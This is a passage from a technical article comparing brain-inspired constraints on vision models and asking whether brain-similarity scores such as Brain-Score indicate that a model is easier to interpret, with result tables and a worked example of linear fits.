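| fixed V1 stage (Piper and colleagues) | ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 58.0 | 57.4 | none |
| fixed V1 stage (Piper and colleagues) | VGG16, Tiny ImageNet | 45.1 | 43.1 | none |
| preference for nearby patches (Hajimiri and colleagues) | ViT-Base, ImageNet | 81.0 | 82.3 | example attention maps |
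| inhibition (van der Wal and colleagues) | ViT-Small, ImageNet | 78.9 | 79.0 | share of attention on objects |
| price on messages (Murphy) | ViT-Tiny, ImageNet-100 | 78.2 | from just over 69 to about 77, depending on the price | tests on single heads |

The mild constraints have almost no effect on performance or even improve it, while the one that makes part of the model simple enough to explain can lower it by several points. This pattern may not hold generally, because the models differ in size and data. None of these studies compared how many features a person can name in models with and without the constraint.

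### What a brain score measures

If models that resemble the brain were also easier to interpret, a developer could use resemblance as a guide and skip some of the readability tests. Researchers usually measure resemblance with benchmarks such as Brain-Score. They show the same pictures to an animal and a model, then fit a weighted sum of the model's activations to each neuron's responses. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to pictures left out of the fit, relative to the highest value possible.

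Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, applied such benchmarks to over 600 models they had trained under controlled conditions. The V1 benchmark consists of the responses of 102 neurons to 315 texture images, and each fit uses about 284 (90%) of the images. The benchmarks for V4 and the inferotemporal cortex use 2,560 images. A behavioural benchmark compares the objects that models confuse with one another to those that primates confuse.

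Neural alignment levelled off near 0.48, while behavioural alignment kept rising. Their fitted curves give these scores:

| Training computation (operations) | Neural alignment | Behavioural alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²¹ | 0.45 | 0.54 |

Gokce and Schrimpf point out that the curves may not hold beyond the range of models tested. Adding data helped more than adding parameters, provided the data were varied. Training on handwritten digits, the neocognitron's original task, barely changed the scores.

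Architecture affected neural scores mainly at the start of training. ResNets and EfficientNets, which are fully convolutional, scored fairly high before any training. Vision transformers began much lower, but with enough data all the architectures converged to similar scores. Only the convolutional models have bounded receptive fields built in, so the score cannot be used to tell whether a model has the neocognitron's structure.

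V1 gained the least from extra training computation, but this does not mean that the models had already explained it. The benchmark has only 102 neurons and a few hundred textures, so it may miss differences that bars, gratings or natural scenes would reveal. The method of comparison also matters. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) found, in two sets of human brain scans, that the answer depends on how researchers normalise the responses.

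### Whether better models are more brain-like

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) are more pessimistic in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. On three benchmarks, alignment with primate vision stopped improving as networks approached or passed human accuracy, and in some cases it fell. They suggest that the networks may have adopted visual strategies that primates don't use. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) had already reported a decline in alignment with the inferotemporal cortex.

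Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) found the opposite trend in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They trained versions of DINOv3 that differed in architecture, training and type of image, and compared them with human brain recordings. Larger models with more training resembled the brain more.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Gokce and Schrimpf used recordings from monkey neurons and models trained mostly to classify pictures, while Raugel and colleagues used human recordings and models trained without labels. "Behaviour" is also ambiguous, since a network can confuse the same objects as a person does while relying on different parts of the picture. Saying that a model is becoming more or less like the brain therefore means little without naming the benchmark.

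### A high score from unreadable units

Even a perfect score would not make a model readable, because the fit can combine units in any way that works. Suppose a V1 neuron responds to vertical edges and not to fur. A model has two units, one that adds its evidence for edges and fur and one that subtracts fur from edges:

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Half the sum | V1 neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
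| vertical edge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| fur | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The fit predicts the neuron perfectly, but neither unit detects vertical edges alone. Similarly, rotating the residual stream does not change a plain linear fit's predictions.

Measures that depend on the choice of units can lead to different conclusions. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) compared AlexNet with three visual pathways in the human brain. A standard measure that ignores rotations gave 0.35 for the ventral pathway, which handles object recognition, and about 0.2 for the other two. A measure that matches individual components gave 0.19 for the ventral pathway and only about 0.05 for the others, close to the level of an untrained network. Even this measure compares components with the brain and does not assess whether a person can name them.

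Two models can also get the same score but work differently. Rodríguez and colleagues found that their new HMAX and standard convolutional networks predicted the responses of inferotemporal neurons equally well in the usual test. They then fitted the prediction on objects of one size and tested it on other sizes. HMAX's predictions stayed accurate, while those of the convolutional networks became much worse. This kind of test can show whether a model shares a particular mechanism with the cortex.

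### When a constraint is worth imposing

All these constraints require new training, so they cannot help someone who has to explain Gemma 3 as it is. For someone training a new vision encoder, how strict a constraint is matters more than whether it comes from biology. If the first three layers let each patch attend only to itself and its eight neighbours, no token can depend on more than a 7 by 7 block of patches after the third layer, and no masking test is needed to establish this. A preference for nearby patches does not guarantee such a limit.

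A strict limit on attention need not prevent high accuracy. Swin, a transformer that confines attention to windows, reached 83.4% on ImageNet in Hajimiri and colleagues' comparison, against 81.0% for a standard transformer of nearly the same size. Swin also differs in other ways, so the windows may not be the reason for its higher accuracy.

A constraint is worth imposing when it guarantees something that an explanation needs and the loss in accuracy is acceptable. It can also be worthwhile in a small research model that nobody plans to deploy, as in Murphy's work, where the aim is to see which messages between patches matter most. A higher brain score alone is a much weaker reason to impose a constraint.

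To test whether a constraint makes an encoder easier to read, a developer could train two encoders on the same data, one with the constraint and one without, and run the same readability tests on both. A weaker model may be easier to read simply because it does less, so the developer should also test a third encoder that is unconstrained but small enough to match the constrained one in accuracy. If the third encoder is just as readable, the constraint itself has not improved readability.

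The developer should then repeat the tests with a language model attached, because the language model's attention can undo a limit on the encoder's receptive fields. The studies of all five approaches used only vision models.
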